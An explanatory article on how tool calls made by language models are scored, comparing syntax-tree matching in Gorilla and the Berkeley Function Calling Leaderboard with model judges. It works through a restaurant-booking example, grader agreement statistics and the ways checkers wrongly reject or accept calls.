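# Scoring Tool Calls by Language Models: Syntax-Tree Matching and Model Judges Compared

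## What is scored, and the two kinds of grader

A language model produces only text, so it needs outside software to reserve a table or issue a refund. It uses that software through tool calls, each of which is a function name with argument values that the model outputs for a separate program to run. Developers test this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of requests. The model responds to each request, a grader decides whether the resulting call is correct, and the model's score is the share of correct calls.

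Large benchmarks contain thousands of requests, so the grader is usually a program. One common design parses each call into a tree and compares its parts with a recorded answer by fixed rules. Another asks a second language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4, to judge the call. For both designs, someone must first decide what counts as correct.

### How a tool call works

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. An application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools it may use. The model answers with a tool call. The application runs its own code with the values in that call, sends the result back, and receives either a final reply in ordinary language or further calls. Only the application acts directly on outside systems, such as a booking system or a bank account, so the effect of a call depends on its text and on how the application's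 code handles it.

A schema describes each tool to the model in machine-readable form. It gives the tool's name, its arguments, their types (text, whole number, true or false) and which arguments a call must include. OpenAI writes both schemas and arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A response may contain one call, several, or none.

### One request and six predictions

Suppose that a user writes to a booking assistant: "Book a table for four at Luigi's on 12 December 2026 at 7 pm; it's a birthday." The assistant has one tool, `book_table(restaurant, date, time, party_size, notes)`. The schema asks for text in the first three arguments, with the date as year-month-day and the time on the 24-hour clock. It asks for a whole number in `party_size`. The last argument, `notes`, takes free text and is optional. The makers of the test have recorded the call that they regard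 as correct, which is the reference:

`book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", date="2026-12-12", time="19:00", party_size=4)`

Six attempts at the same request might differ from the reference as follows.

| | What the model wrote | Fits the schema? | Serves the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same arguments in another order | Yes | Yes |
| B | `party_size="4"`, as text | No | Depends on the software |
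| C | `restaurant="Luigis"` | Yes | Depends on the software |
| D | `notes="birthday"` added | Yes | Yes, though the reference lacks it |
| E | `date="2026-12-21"` | Yes | No |
| F | The reference call, made twice | Yes, each time | Probably not |

Only A and E are indisputable. Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a guide to its Claude models, describes almost the same case as B, in which a booking system needs a whole number of passengers and a model may supply "2" or "two" and break the function. Other software converts "4" to 4 automatically, and the booking for four succeeds. The missing apostrophe in C does no harm if the tool searches for restaurants by approximate name, but the booking fails if the tool requires an exact match.

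D is disputable for another reason. The user did mention the birthday, and the schema has a field for such remarks, so D gives the restaurant more information than the reference does. A strict reader could reply that the user asked for a table and didn't ask for the restaurant to be told about the birthday.

The effect of F depends on whether the booking system treats the second call as a repeat or as a new booking. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the maker of a tool declare that calling it again with the same arguments is safe. Otherwise, the default is that a repeat call is not safe. Under that default, F reserves two tables.

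### Three meanings of "correct"

One sense in which a call can be correct is that it is well-formed. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), which filters out bad calls before they run, tests for this with three rules: the function must be among the tools on offer, the argument names must match the schema and include every required one, and each value must have the right type. B fails the third rule, while the other five predictions, including E, pass all three.

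Developers can now enforce this kind of correctness while the model is writing. The "strict" modes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer block any output that would break the schema, which would rule out B. Strict modes can also change what a correct call looks like. OpenAI requires a strict schema to list every argument as required and to mark the optional ones by allowing an empty value, `null`. A model would then have to write `notes=null` to leave the notes blank, and a scorer that treated this as an unwanted extra argument would reject a correct booking.

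Enforcing the format does little to improve the content. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models with and without enforcement. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement changed their accuracy against reference calls by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. The accuracy gain probably comes from calls that already had the right content but were badly formatted. Being well-formed is therefore not enough to make a call good, and it isn't necessary either if only the content counts.

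Software between the model and its target complicates scoring because it can introduce failures of its own. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined 335 failures in programs that let a model operate a computer's screen, and located 82 of them at the step where the program turns the model's chosen action into a tool call. One program's parser stopped because the model had wrapped its JSON in formatting marks, although the action inside was recoverable. A call can also satisfy the schema but carry out the wrong operation if an adapter changes what its parameters mean. A scorer that looks only at the call will miss this second kind of failure, and it is debatable whether the model is to blame for it.

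The second meaning of "correct" is "same as the reference". It is cheap to test, but it assumes that the reference is right and that nothing else is. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, a system that picks the cheapest adequate model for each tool-using request, give an example against the idea that nothing else is right. A user asks for the sales tax on purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. One response makes three calls in that order with the states written out. Another starts with Portland, shortens the states to "OR", "IL" and "CA", and turns Chicago into "CHI". They count both as correct. (One may wonder about "CHI", which a real tax service might not recognise. It is the same doubt that hangs over "Luigis".)

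Similarity to the reference can't replace an exact match as the test either. In a share-trading example that Agarwal and colleagues take from a benchmark, the correct call buys 150 shares. Changing "Buy" to "Sell" reverses the trade, and adding a zero makes it ten times as large, but in both cases nearly all of the text still matches the reference. E has a similar error, with two digits of the date swapped so that the table is booked nine days too late.

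The reference can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed ConFETTI, a benchmark of 506 conversational turns written by people, and corrected the reference for 71 of them (14%). They also edited the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always because a user had given a date without a year but the reference specified one. For example, a user said "the 25th of December" and the reference required 25 December 2023. The true rate of wrong references may be higher than 14%, because GPT-5 screened the entries and a human reviewed only those it flagged.

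The third meaning, "does what the user asked", is the one that matters to the user, and the schema and the reference are stand-ins for it. It is also the hardest to establish. Running the call and checking the outcome would help, but Agarwal and colleagues found this infeasible for most of their data, which spans thousands of tools, many of them other companies' private services. Even a successful run leaves some questions open, such as whether a user who got a table at Luigi's wanted the restaurant to know about the birthday.

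Sometimes a model should call nothing because none of the available tools fits the request. A model that always calls something can look competent on a test that leaves out such cases. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), a study of voice assistants, reports that one system scored zero on 240 such requests because it called the only available function every time. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, models correctly made no call in 46% to 91.5% of such cases, depending on the model, a wider spread than in the accuracy of their calls.

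### The tree check and the model judge

A tree check is a deterministic scorer that parses a call into a syntax tree (in full, abstract syntax tree, or AST) and compares its name and arguments with the reference. The tree keeps the structure of the code and drops its spacing and punctuation. For the booking, the function name `book_table` sits at the top, with one branch for each argument and its value. The scorer compares the function names first and then the arguments. The reference may list several accepted values for each argument, such as "19:00" and "7 pm". A passes because the scorer looks arguments up by name, whereas a plain text comparison would reject it because the characters come in a different order. The tree check still enforces types strictly, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) points out, so B fails. C passes only if the makers of the test listed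 "Luigis" as an accepted value or set the scorer to ignore apostrophes.

In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the best-known benchmark for tool calls, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write that the field had long lacked a standard test partly because it is hard to decide when a call is valid. Their scorer checks the structure of each call without running the tool, so it can cover thousands of functions. It also gives the same verdict every time for the same call and reference. *Notation Matters* (2026), which ran four benchmarks to compare data formats, rates the Berkeley benchmark as the most reproducible of the four for this reason, and notes that a syntax-tree check avoids the cost and variance of a model judge.

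A model judge is a language model prompted to grade a predicted solution, which consists of the tested model's calls and, in some tests, its final answer. The prompt contains the user's request, the prediction and instructions for grading. It may also contain the tool's documentation and a reference. A judge can accept variations that nobody foresaw, which a tree check cannot. For example, it can weigh D against the words "it's a birthday" and conclude that the note is welcome. It can also grade without a reference, which suits requests from real users, for whom nobody has recorded a correct call. However, every verdict costs money, and a judge may grade the same prediction differently a second time or misread a date.

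Researchers often combine the two. *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tests models on spoken requests, scores the ConFETTI conversations with a looser tree check. Function names and numbers must match exactly, while a separate model measures how closely text values match in meaning. Because labelled references are scarce outside benchmarks, the paper also has GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same conversations without references. *UniACE* (2026) instructs a model judge to imitate a tree check. For requests that need several calls, its prompt tells the judge to ignore their order but require the exact number, a rule that F would fail. Such instructions remove much of the flexibility that is the usual reason for using a model judge.

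Both methods entered tool-use testing in 2023. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) matched syntax trees to score calls to machine-learning libraries. In those libraries, more than 40 models could classify the same image, and ordinary software tests could not show which choices were equivalent. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 grade solutions with a human-written answer for reference. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT as a judge with no fixed reference, on the ground that there were unlimited ways to reach a solution.

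### Wrong verdicts and agreement between graders

A grader can make two kinds of error: a false rejection, which scores a correct call as wrong, and a false acceptance, which scores a wrong call as correct. Agarwal and colleagues found a false rejection when a model asked a tool for 50 top players and left out the page number. The reference gave the page as 0, which the tool's documentation listed as the default, but the Berkeley tree check marked the call as wrong for the missing argument. The same team tried a strong language model as a judge and abandoned it, partly because it often passed calls whose values were subtly wrong. In the booking example, rejecting A would be a false rejection and accepting E would be a false acceptance. B, C and D can't be labelled this way until someone decides which meaning of "correct" the test should use.

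False rejections make a capable model look worse than it is, and false acceptances hide harmful errors. Both can also change how models rank if they affect some models more than others. For example, a model that habitually fills in optional fields will lose more points than other models under a scorer that rejects D.

To find out how often a grader errs, researchers usually compare its verdicts with those of people, or with those of another grader. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose that a tree check and a model judge both score 100 calls:

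| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tree check accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Tree check rejects | 5 | 5 |

The two graders agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 calls, so raw agreement is 90%. Chance could explain much of this, because each grader accepts 90 calls. If each chose its 90 acceptances at random, both would accept a given call with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree on 82% of the calls.

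Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

The graders' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. A common scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", although its inventors offered no evidence for the boundaries. The table shows that agreement is weak on rejections, since at least one grader rejected 15 of the calls but both rejected only 5 of those. A program that accepted all 100 calls without reading them would also reach 90% raw agreement with either grader, but its kappa would be 0.

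Kappa depends on the mix of calls as well as on the graders. If both graders had accepted 45 calls and rejected 45, with the same 5 disputed each way, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. Tool-call tests tend towards the lopsided case because strong models get most of the easy calls right. Neither figure shows which grader is right when they differ. If both accept the table on 21 December, that call counts as agreement.

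## How a syntax-tree check scores a call

Two influential tree checks came from a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Gorilla* (2023, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024) looks up the model's call in a database to identify the tool it chose. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL, 2024) compares every argument with a list of accepted values. The two checks treat optional arguments differently, so the booking with the birthday note (prediction D) passes Gorilla's check but fails the leaderboard's.

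### Gorilla: finding the call in a database

Gorilla is a language model that Patil and colleagues trained to write calls to machine-learning libraries. To test it, they built APIBench, a collection of 1,645 calls that load ready-made models from three public hubs: 94 from Torch Hub, 626 from TensorFlow Hub and 925 from Hugging Face. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that one piece of software offers to others.) GPT-4 then wrote ten requests for each call and was told not to name the API. Each request therefore describes a task, such as classifying images, and the tested model must choose the call.

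The scorer parses the model's output and searches the database for an entry that matches the call:

```
parse the output into a syntax tree
find the node of the API call, such as torch.hub.load
search the database for an entry with the same function
    and the same values for the chosen arguments
no entry matches                      -> hallucination
an entry matches, wrong for request   -> error
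an entry matches, right for request   -> accurate
```

The paper's own example is this call, which loads an image classifier:

`torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision:v0.10.0', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`

In the tree, `torch`, `hub` and `load` form a path from the top, and the arguments are below `load`. For each function in the database, Patil and colleagues chose the arguments that must match. For `torch.hub.load` these are the repository and the model name, so the scorer identifies the call by finding an entry with `pytorch/vision` and `densenet121`. It ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional.

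Changing `densenet121` to `densenet201` would make the call match a different entry, and an invented name such as `densenet500` would match none. Changing `pretrained=True` to `pretrained=False` would not affect the match, although the call would then load a network without its trained weights, which is useless for classification.

Every call falls into one of the three groups, so the shares for accuracy, error and hallucination add up to 100%. A pass rate alone would not separate errors from hallucinations. Patil and colleagues found that GPT-4, working without documentation on Torch Hub requests, was accurate in 38.7% of cases, called the wrong tool in 24.7% and hallucinated in 36.6%. When they put the right page of documentation in the prompt, hallucination fell to 0.5% and accuracy rose to 66.1%, but errors rose to 33.3%.

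A call counts as a hallucination here if it matches nothing in the database, so the measure's accuracy depends on how complete the database is. TensorFlow Hub held 801 models when Patil and colleagues collected their data, and they left out 175 with little or no documentation. A correct call to one of those 175 would count as a hallucination. Hugging Face, with about 200,000 models, was far too large to cover, so for every language model except Gorilla they checked only whether the answer named the right domain, which amounts to a multiple-choice question. Gorilla was therefore scored differently from the other language models on that hub.

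A match also covers less than the whole request. Some requests set a condition, for example that an image classifier must reach a certain accuracy on a standard test. Patil and colleagues scored these conditions separately. Without documentation, GPT-3.5 reached 73.9% on the tree match for such requests but met the accuracy condition in only 43.7%. (In a check by hand of 100 of Gorilla's outputs, people and the tree match arrived at the same pass rate.)

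### The Berkeley leaderboard and its accepted values

The leaderboard opened in February 2024, according to G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's code repository. Its makers added "live" requests contributed by companies and users in August 2024, conversations of several turns that September, and tasks involving web search and memory in July 2025. Conversations need a different scorer, one that looks at the state of the system after the calls. For single requests, the tree check applies to these categories, most of which exist in a live and a non-live form:

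| Category | Tools on offer | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One | One call |
| Multiple | Several | One call |
| Parallel | One | Several calls |
| Parallel multiple | Several | Several calls |
| Irrelevance | None that fits | No call |
| Relevance (live only) | At least one that fits | Any call |

Patil and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that the method scales to thousands of functions and several programming languages. The exact rules are in the code. They appear in full in Llama Stack's *feat* (short for "feature"), a code change that copies the checker into Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models.

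For the table at Luigi's, a reference with accepted values might read:

`{"book_table": {"restaurant": ["Luigi's"], "date": ["2026-12-12"], "time": ["19:00", "7 pm"], "party_size": [4]}}`

For a single call, the checker in Llama Stack then runs these tests in order and stops at the first failure:

```
function name differs from the schema's           -> fail
a required argument is missing                    -> fail
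for each argument that the model wrote:
    not in the schema, or not in the reference    -> fail
    value has the wrong type                      -> fail
    value is not among the accepted values        -> fail
an argument in the reference is missing, and
    its accepted values do not include ""         -> fail
otherwise                                         -> pass
```

Before scoring a call, the checker has to find it. For Python, it deletes line breaks and parses the text with Python's own parser. From the resulting tree, it builds a table with the function's name and, under it, each argument's name and value. It also evaluates simple arithmetic, so `party_size=2+2` counts as 4.

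The checker extracts only arguments passed by name. Python would run `book_table("Luigi's", "2026-12-12", "19:00", 4)`, matching the values to parameters by their order, but the checker drops all four values and then fails the call because its required arguments are missing. It also fails a response that puts a correct call inside a sentence of explanation, because the sentence isn't valid Python.

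**Optional arguments.** The schema shows which arguments a call may omit in general, but a particular request may require one of them. If a user asks for prices in euros, a call that leaves out the currency is wrong even though the schema permits it. The reference answer for each request therefore includes an empty string among an optional argument's accepted values if the model may leave that argument out. With `"notes": ["", "birthday"]`, a booking call could omit the note or set it to "birthday".

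If the reference lists an optional argument without the empty string that marks it as optional, the check treats the argument as required. This is probably why it rejected the request for 50 top players, which Agarwal and colleagues found to be a wrong rejection. The reference listed page 0, and the model's call omitted the page number, leaving it at the default. The check also rejects `null`, the empty value that OpenAI's strict mode calls for. A call with `notes=None`, Python's version of `null`, fails as an unexpected argument if the reference lacks `notes`. If the reference marks `notes` with an empty string, the call fails on type because `None` isn't text.

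Each value must have the type given in the schema, except that Python calls may use an integer where the schema specifies a float. So 5 passes as a float, but 4.0 fails as an integer. Booleans must be actual Boolean values, not strings such as "true". For lists, the checker also tests the type of the items, one level deep.

The checker relaxes type matching in two cases. First, Python distinguishes lists from tuples (fixed sequences), but the checker converts tuples to lists because the reference files can't store tuples. The developers acknowledge in a comment that this lets some wrong calls pass. Second, when the right answer is the name of a variable, the reference stores that name as text, and the checker then accepts text for an argument that should be a number.

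The checker normalises the model's text and the expected text before comparing them. It removes spaces and seven punctuation marks (comma, full stop, slash, hyphen, underscore, asterisk and caret), changes capitals to lower case and turns single quotation marks into double ones. The developers say they don't want to penalise a model for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024".

In the booking, the date "2026/12/12" passes because the checker reduces both it and the expected date to 20261212. "12/12/2026" becomes 12122026 and fails, as does "12 December 2026", unless the test's makers listed those forms as acceptable. "7 PM" matches "7 pm", but "1900" fails against "19:00" because the checker doesn't remove colons.

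The checker normalises the text items in a list and then compares the whole list in order. If the reference has `["Paris", "Rome"]`, the reverse order fails, even for a tool that ignores order. Both orders can pass if the reference lists both, but three cities have 6 possible orders and five have 120. *UniACE* turns the leaderboard's rules into instructions for a model judge but lets a reordered list pass, depending on the API.

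A dictionary is a set of named values inside one argument, such as a street, a town and a postcode inside `address`. The reference lists accepted values for each name. An unknown name fails, and a missing one fails unless an empty string marks it as optional. The developers note that the function can't handle dictionaries inside dictionaries and that their dataset had none at the time. Agarwal and colleagues later recorded false rejections involving nested structures. A list of dictionaries must contain the same number as the reference, in the same order.

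Numbers and logical values get no normalisation. They must equal an accepted value, without any tolerance for rounding.

For Java and JavaScript, the checker uses a separate parser and expects arguments in the form `name=value`. This form is a convention of the benchmark, as Java itself has no named arguments. The parser returns every value as text. A converter then changes the text to the schema's type, for example a whole number for a Java `long` or a dictionary for a `HashMap`, and the comparison proceeds as for Python. The developers point out that the type test is meaningful only in Python, since a converted value always has the expected type.

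### Several calls, and no call

When a request needs several calls, the checker first counts the model's calls and fails the response if the number differs from the reference. It then takes each reference call in turn and searches the model's unmatched calls for one that passes all the tests. The order of the model's calls is not supposed to matter. If any reference call has no match, the whole response fails. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a method of training models to call tools, describes this as an all-or-nothing principle.

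The checker's simple matching can reject a correct response. Suppose a user wants two tables, one on either 12 or 13 December and one on 12 December, and the model books the 12th and then the 13th. The checker pairs the flexible booking with the first call that fits, the one for the 12th. Only the 13th is left for the other booking, so the response fails. It would have passed if the model had written the same calls in the opposite order. This can happen only when the accepted values of two calls overlap, so it is probably rare.

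In the irrelevance tests, the checker tries to extract a call, and the model passes if extraction fails or yields nothing. A refusal in English therefore passes, but so does a call with a missing bracket, because the parser can't read it. The relevance tests reverse the condition, so any readable call passes, even one to the wrong function with nonsensical arguments.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares which rules models break after training on one of three datasets: the paper's own, APIGen or ToolACE. On the 240 irrelevance tests, every failure was a call to a tool whose name or arguments resembled the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". The model trained on the paper's data failed this way 17 times, the ToolACE model 11 times and the APIGen model 6 times.

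On the 200 parallel multiple tests, the failures divide as follows. I have left the final row as what remains of 100%.

| | Paper's own data | APIGen | ToolACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readable list of calls | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong number of calls | 10% | 5.5% | 36% |
| Right number, but a name or value differs | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Pass | 80% | 83.5% | 55% |

The ToolACE model comes last because of the counting rule. When it made the right number of calls, it got their content wrong in roughly 11% of cases, about as often as the other two models.

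Some of the leaderboard's single-request tests run the call and compare the results without checking the arguments. In one example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for another testing framework, a user asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that shows a six 60% of the time. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which gives about 0.13%. A call with `k=15` and `p=0.4`, which counts the rolls that aren't sixes, gives the same number apart from possible rounding. A check on the result could accept this call, but a tree check would reject it unless the benchmark's makers had anticipated it.

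### The six bookings under these rules

Only one of the six predictions for Luigi's passes the Berkeley checker:

| | Verdict | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| A: arguments in another order | Pass | The checker looks up arguments by name |
| B: `party_size="4"` | Fail | Type: text in place of a whole number |
| C: `restaurant="Luigis"` | Fail | Accepted values: normalisation keeps the apostrophe |
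| D: `notes="birthday"` added | Fail | Unexpected argument: the reference has no `notes` |
| E: `date="2026-12-21"` | Fail | Accepted values: no listed date matches |
| F: the call made twice | Fail | Number of calls |

Adding "Luigis" to the accepted names would make C pass. D is harder to fix. Marking `notes` as optional with an empty string would only make it fail a different rule, because "birthday" is not an empty string. The accepted values would have to include "birthday", "It's a birthday", "birthday dinner" and whatever else a model might reasonably write. Lists of accepted values suit dates and numbers much better than free text.

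Adding "4" as text to the accepted values fixes B, but only if the text comes before the number 4, because the checker takes its alternative type from the first entry in the list. This is a side effect of the exception for variables.

Gorilla's approach would give a different result for D. If the makers chose the four required arguments for matching, the scorer would ignore the note and find the right entry. It would still reject E, and it would also reject C unless its comparison allowed for the apostrophe. It doesn't cover F, because Patil and colleagues designed it for one call at a time.

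### When the call is already structured data

Many models return calls as JSON rather than Python, through a developer interface such as OpenAI's, with the function's name in one field and the arguments in another. An ordinary JSON parser turns this into the same table of names and values that the Berkeley checker builds from a Python tree, and every later test works on that table. Many scores with "AST" in their name therefore come from comparing the fields of a parsed JSON object, with no Python syntax tree involved.

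The format still affects the score because extraction can fail differently in each format. A model that writes Python can lose a point by leaving out argument names or adding a remark. JSON arguments always have names, and the interface normally separates remarks from calls.

OpenAI's developer interface doesn't allow full stops in function names, so a tool called `math.factorial` has to become `math_factorial`. The Berkeley code had a rule that made the same change to the expected name for OpenAI, Mistral and Google models, so that the two names would match. Llama Stack's developers removed that rule from their copy, where a call to `math_factorial` fails at the first test unless other software has changed the name back.

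### Why two "BFCL scores" may not be comparable

The reference answers change as well as the code. Gorilla's release notes, which cover the whole Berkeley project, list corrections to the accepted answers in the parallel and parallel multiple categories. A model tested before and after such a correction can receive different scores for identical output.

Other researchers write their own scorers for the same requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares three ways of letting a model call tools on 309 requests sampled from eight categories of the leaderboard's fourth version. The sample leaves out the irrelevance tests. The paper's scorer normalises values and passes a response if every required call is present with the right arguments. As worded, that rule doesn't penalise extra calls, so F might pass.

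The overall score on the leaderboard now depends mostly on other tests. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the language model GLM-4.6 at 87.56% on non-live calls, 80.90% on live calls, 84.96% on irrelevance, 68.00% on conversations, 77.50% on web search and 55.70% on memory. Its overall score of 72.38% matches a weighting of 10% for each of the first three results, 30% for conversations, and 40% for the average of web search and memory. With these weights, gaining five points on live calls would raise the overall score by half a point.

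In Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* package, the summary columns count every category that the user didn't run as zero. If the user runs only the simple calls, a model that gets them all right will still have a very low overall score.

### Partial credit

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a booking with one wrong digit scores the same as a call to a weather service. Partial-credit scorers distinguish between them by counting the parts that match. Let *m* be the number of arguments in the prediction that match the reference, *p* the number that the model wrote and *r* the number in the reference. Then

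recall = *m* / *r*, precision = *m* / *p*, and F1 = 2*m* / (*p* + *r*).

Recall is the share of the reference that the model reproduced, precision is the share of the model's output that was right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In D, the model wrote five arguments, and four of them match the four in the reference, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4 = 1, and F1 is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. In F, the second booking adds four arguments that match nothing, which lowers F1 to 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

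| | Pass or fail | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| E | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Recall alone is a poor choice because it gives full marks to the double booking. F1 corrects this and puts D close to the top, where most people would probably want it. But F1 counts matching arguments without weighting them by importance, so it scores C and E equally, although the missing apostrophe may do no harm and the wrong date leaves four people without a table on the evening they wanted.

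Choosing between pass-or-fail and partial-credit scoring can reverse a ranking. A model that gets half of its calls perfect and the other half completely wrong scores 50% under either method. Another that always gets three out of four arguments right scores 0% on pass or fail and 75% with partial credit. A user who wants working bookings should prefer the first model, while a developer choosing a model for further training might learn more from the partial-credit score.

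Requiring every call to be correct lowers scores more when a request needs several calls. If a model gets each call right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three calls in a request right in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases, while a score based on the share of correct calls would still be 90%. In the comparison of training data, the ToolACE model trailed the APIGen model by 28.5 points on parallel multiple tests, and most of its failures had the wrong number of calls, usually too few. If every response with the wrong number of calls had earned half a mark, the difference between the models would have shrunk to about 13 points.

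A scorer can also keep the pass-or-fail result and report which rule each failed call broke. The Berkeley checker does this with labels such as "missing required" or "unexpected param". It checks the arguments in the order the model wrote them and stops at the first failure, so the label can depend on that order. A booking with both `party_size="4"` and the wrong date counts as a type error if the party size comes first and as a value error if the date comes first.

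## Where the syntax-tree check gives a wrong verdict

The Berkeley checker's labels record which rule a call broke, but the checker can reject a call that does what the user asked or accept one that is wrong. These errors come from how it extracts the call, how it normalises text, which arguments it compares, the list of accepted values, and the reference itself.

### Correct calls that fail

In one of the leaderboard's live requests, which a user has copied to Hugging Face, a customer wants a latte changed to a large one with coconut milk, extra sweet, with "boiling hot" as the special request. For size, milk and sweetness the reference accepts one value each: "large", "coconut" and "extra". A call that began like this would fail:

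`ChaDri.change_drink(drink_id="latte", new_preferences={"size": "large", "milk_type": "coconut milk", ...})`

The check treats "coconut milk" and "coconut" as different because normalisation doesn't remove words, although a barista would make the same drink for either. The rejection would be fair if the schema limited the milk to fixed options, because the ordering software might then refuse anything else.

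The check can also reject a call because of rounding. A user who is 5 feet 10 inches tall measures 1.778 metres, and `calculate_bmi(weight=70, height=1.78)` fails if the reference lists only 1.778. Floating-point error can cause a mismatch too when the checker does arithmetic for the model. Python evaluates `0.1+0.2` as 0.30000000000000004, which doesn't equal 0.3. The maintainers seem to have met such problems early, since Gorilla's August 2024 release notes list a change to "better handle float value comparison".

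Free text is the worst case, as with the birthday note. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Ana they will be late and will arrive at eight. The reference is `send_message(to="Ana", text="I'm running late, I'll be there at 8")`, and the model writes `text="Sorry, I'm late. See you at 8!"`. The check rejects this call, and it would reject almost any other natural wording. The latte request avoids this problem because the customer dictates the special request in quotation marks and supplies the drink's ID, which few customers do.

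A call can also fail because it includes an argument that the reference omits. If the reference is `get_weather(city="Oslo")` and the model writes `get_weather(city="Oslo", units="metric")`, the checker reports an unexpected argument. If metric units are the tool's default, the two calls do the same thing. This is the reverse of the request for 50 top players, where the model left out a default that the reference included.

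Other false rejections happen before the comparison starts. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* had models write their calls in short Python scripts, which a program then ran. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break:

`from stubs import book_table\nprint(book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", party_size=4, ...))`

If a script has a syntax error, Python can't run it, and the scorer gives the request no credit, whatever calls the script contains. GPT-4o scored 81.9% when it made its calls as JSON and 55.0% when it wrote scripts. GPT-4.1 fell from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. Giving no credit is appropriate for a developer who intends to run the scripts, because they don't work. But if the score is meant to measure whether the model chose the right tool and values, a zero is a false rejection whenever the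 call itself was right.

Changing the notation of the tool descriptions can change a score even when the output format stays the same. In *Notation Matters*, Mistral-Small-24B scored 89% on the leaderboard's non-live requests with tool descriptions in JSON and 53% with descriptions in TOON, a more compact notation, though it had to write its calls in JSON both times. The paper suggests that smaller models have seen little TOON in training and that the strict check penalizes this heavily. The 36-point drop could come from misread tools as well as badly formatted calls, and only the badly formatted calls could be false rejections.

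Small models probably lose the most to extraction failures. Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Tasks*, tested five models with 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters and found that they had significant difficulty keeping to the required output format. Counting extraction failures separately takes almost no extra work and shows how much of a small model's deficit comes from format, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

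### Wrong calls that pass

A scorer can't detect an error in an argument that it doesn't compare. For `torch.hub.load`, Gorilla's check compares only the repository and the model name, so this call passes:

`torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', source='local')`

The last argument tells PyTorch to look for the repository in a folder on the user's disk, where it usually isn't. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 added the same argument but also invented the model name, which the check could detect.

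For Hugging Face's `pipeline` function, Patil and colleagues don't require a model name, because the library has a default model for each task. The check can therefore accept `pipeline("sentiment-analysis")` when the user's customers write in French, even if the default model supports only English.

The Berkeley checker compares every argument, which closes this gap, but its normalisation opens another, because in some values the spaces, punctuation and capitals that it ignores carry the meaning:

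| Reference | Model's value | Both become | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"1.5 mg"` | `"15 mg"` | `15mg` | Ten times the dose |
| `"2026-1-12"` | `"2026-11-2"` | `2026112` | 12 January and 2 November |
| `"-5"` | `"5"` | `5` | Frost and no frost |
| `"final_report.pdf"` | `"finalReport.pdf"` | `finalreportpdf` | Two different files |

The syntax-tree check passes `set_dose(patient="0417", amount="15 mg")` even when the reference amount is 1.5 mg. Salesforce, which turned the leaderboard's requests into speech, lists file names among the things that speech recognition confuses. Its engineers also point out that a company's tax number can look nearly right to a human reader and still make the call fail.

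The Berkeley checker strips punctuation only from text values, while the scorer in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* strips it from all values before matching. If that includes numbers, a temperature of -5 matches 5 and a price of 3.5 matches 35.

Such collisions are probably rare for doses and dates, because the model has to make exactly the error that normalisation hides. They are more likely for file names, user names and product codes, where a misplaced capital or underscore is a typical mistake.

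A program can also fail even though its call is correct. In an example from Patil and colleagues, Gorilla's code loads a suitable model for judging whether comments about a website are positive or negative. A later line uses Python's `zip`, which pairs up the items of two lists, but one of its two inputs is a single number, so the program stops with an error and the user gets no answer. The tree check still accepts the response because the call is correct.

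### Gorilla's comparison with human verdicts

Patil and colleagues compared their tree check with human evaluation. They drew 100 of Gorilla's responses at random from the test set and examined and ran them by hand, because running every response would have required the right libraries, drivers and graphics cards for hundreds of different models.

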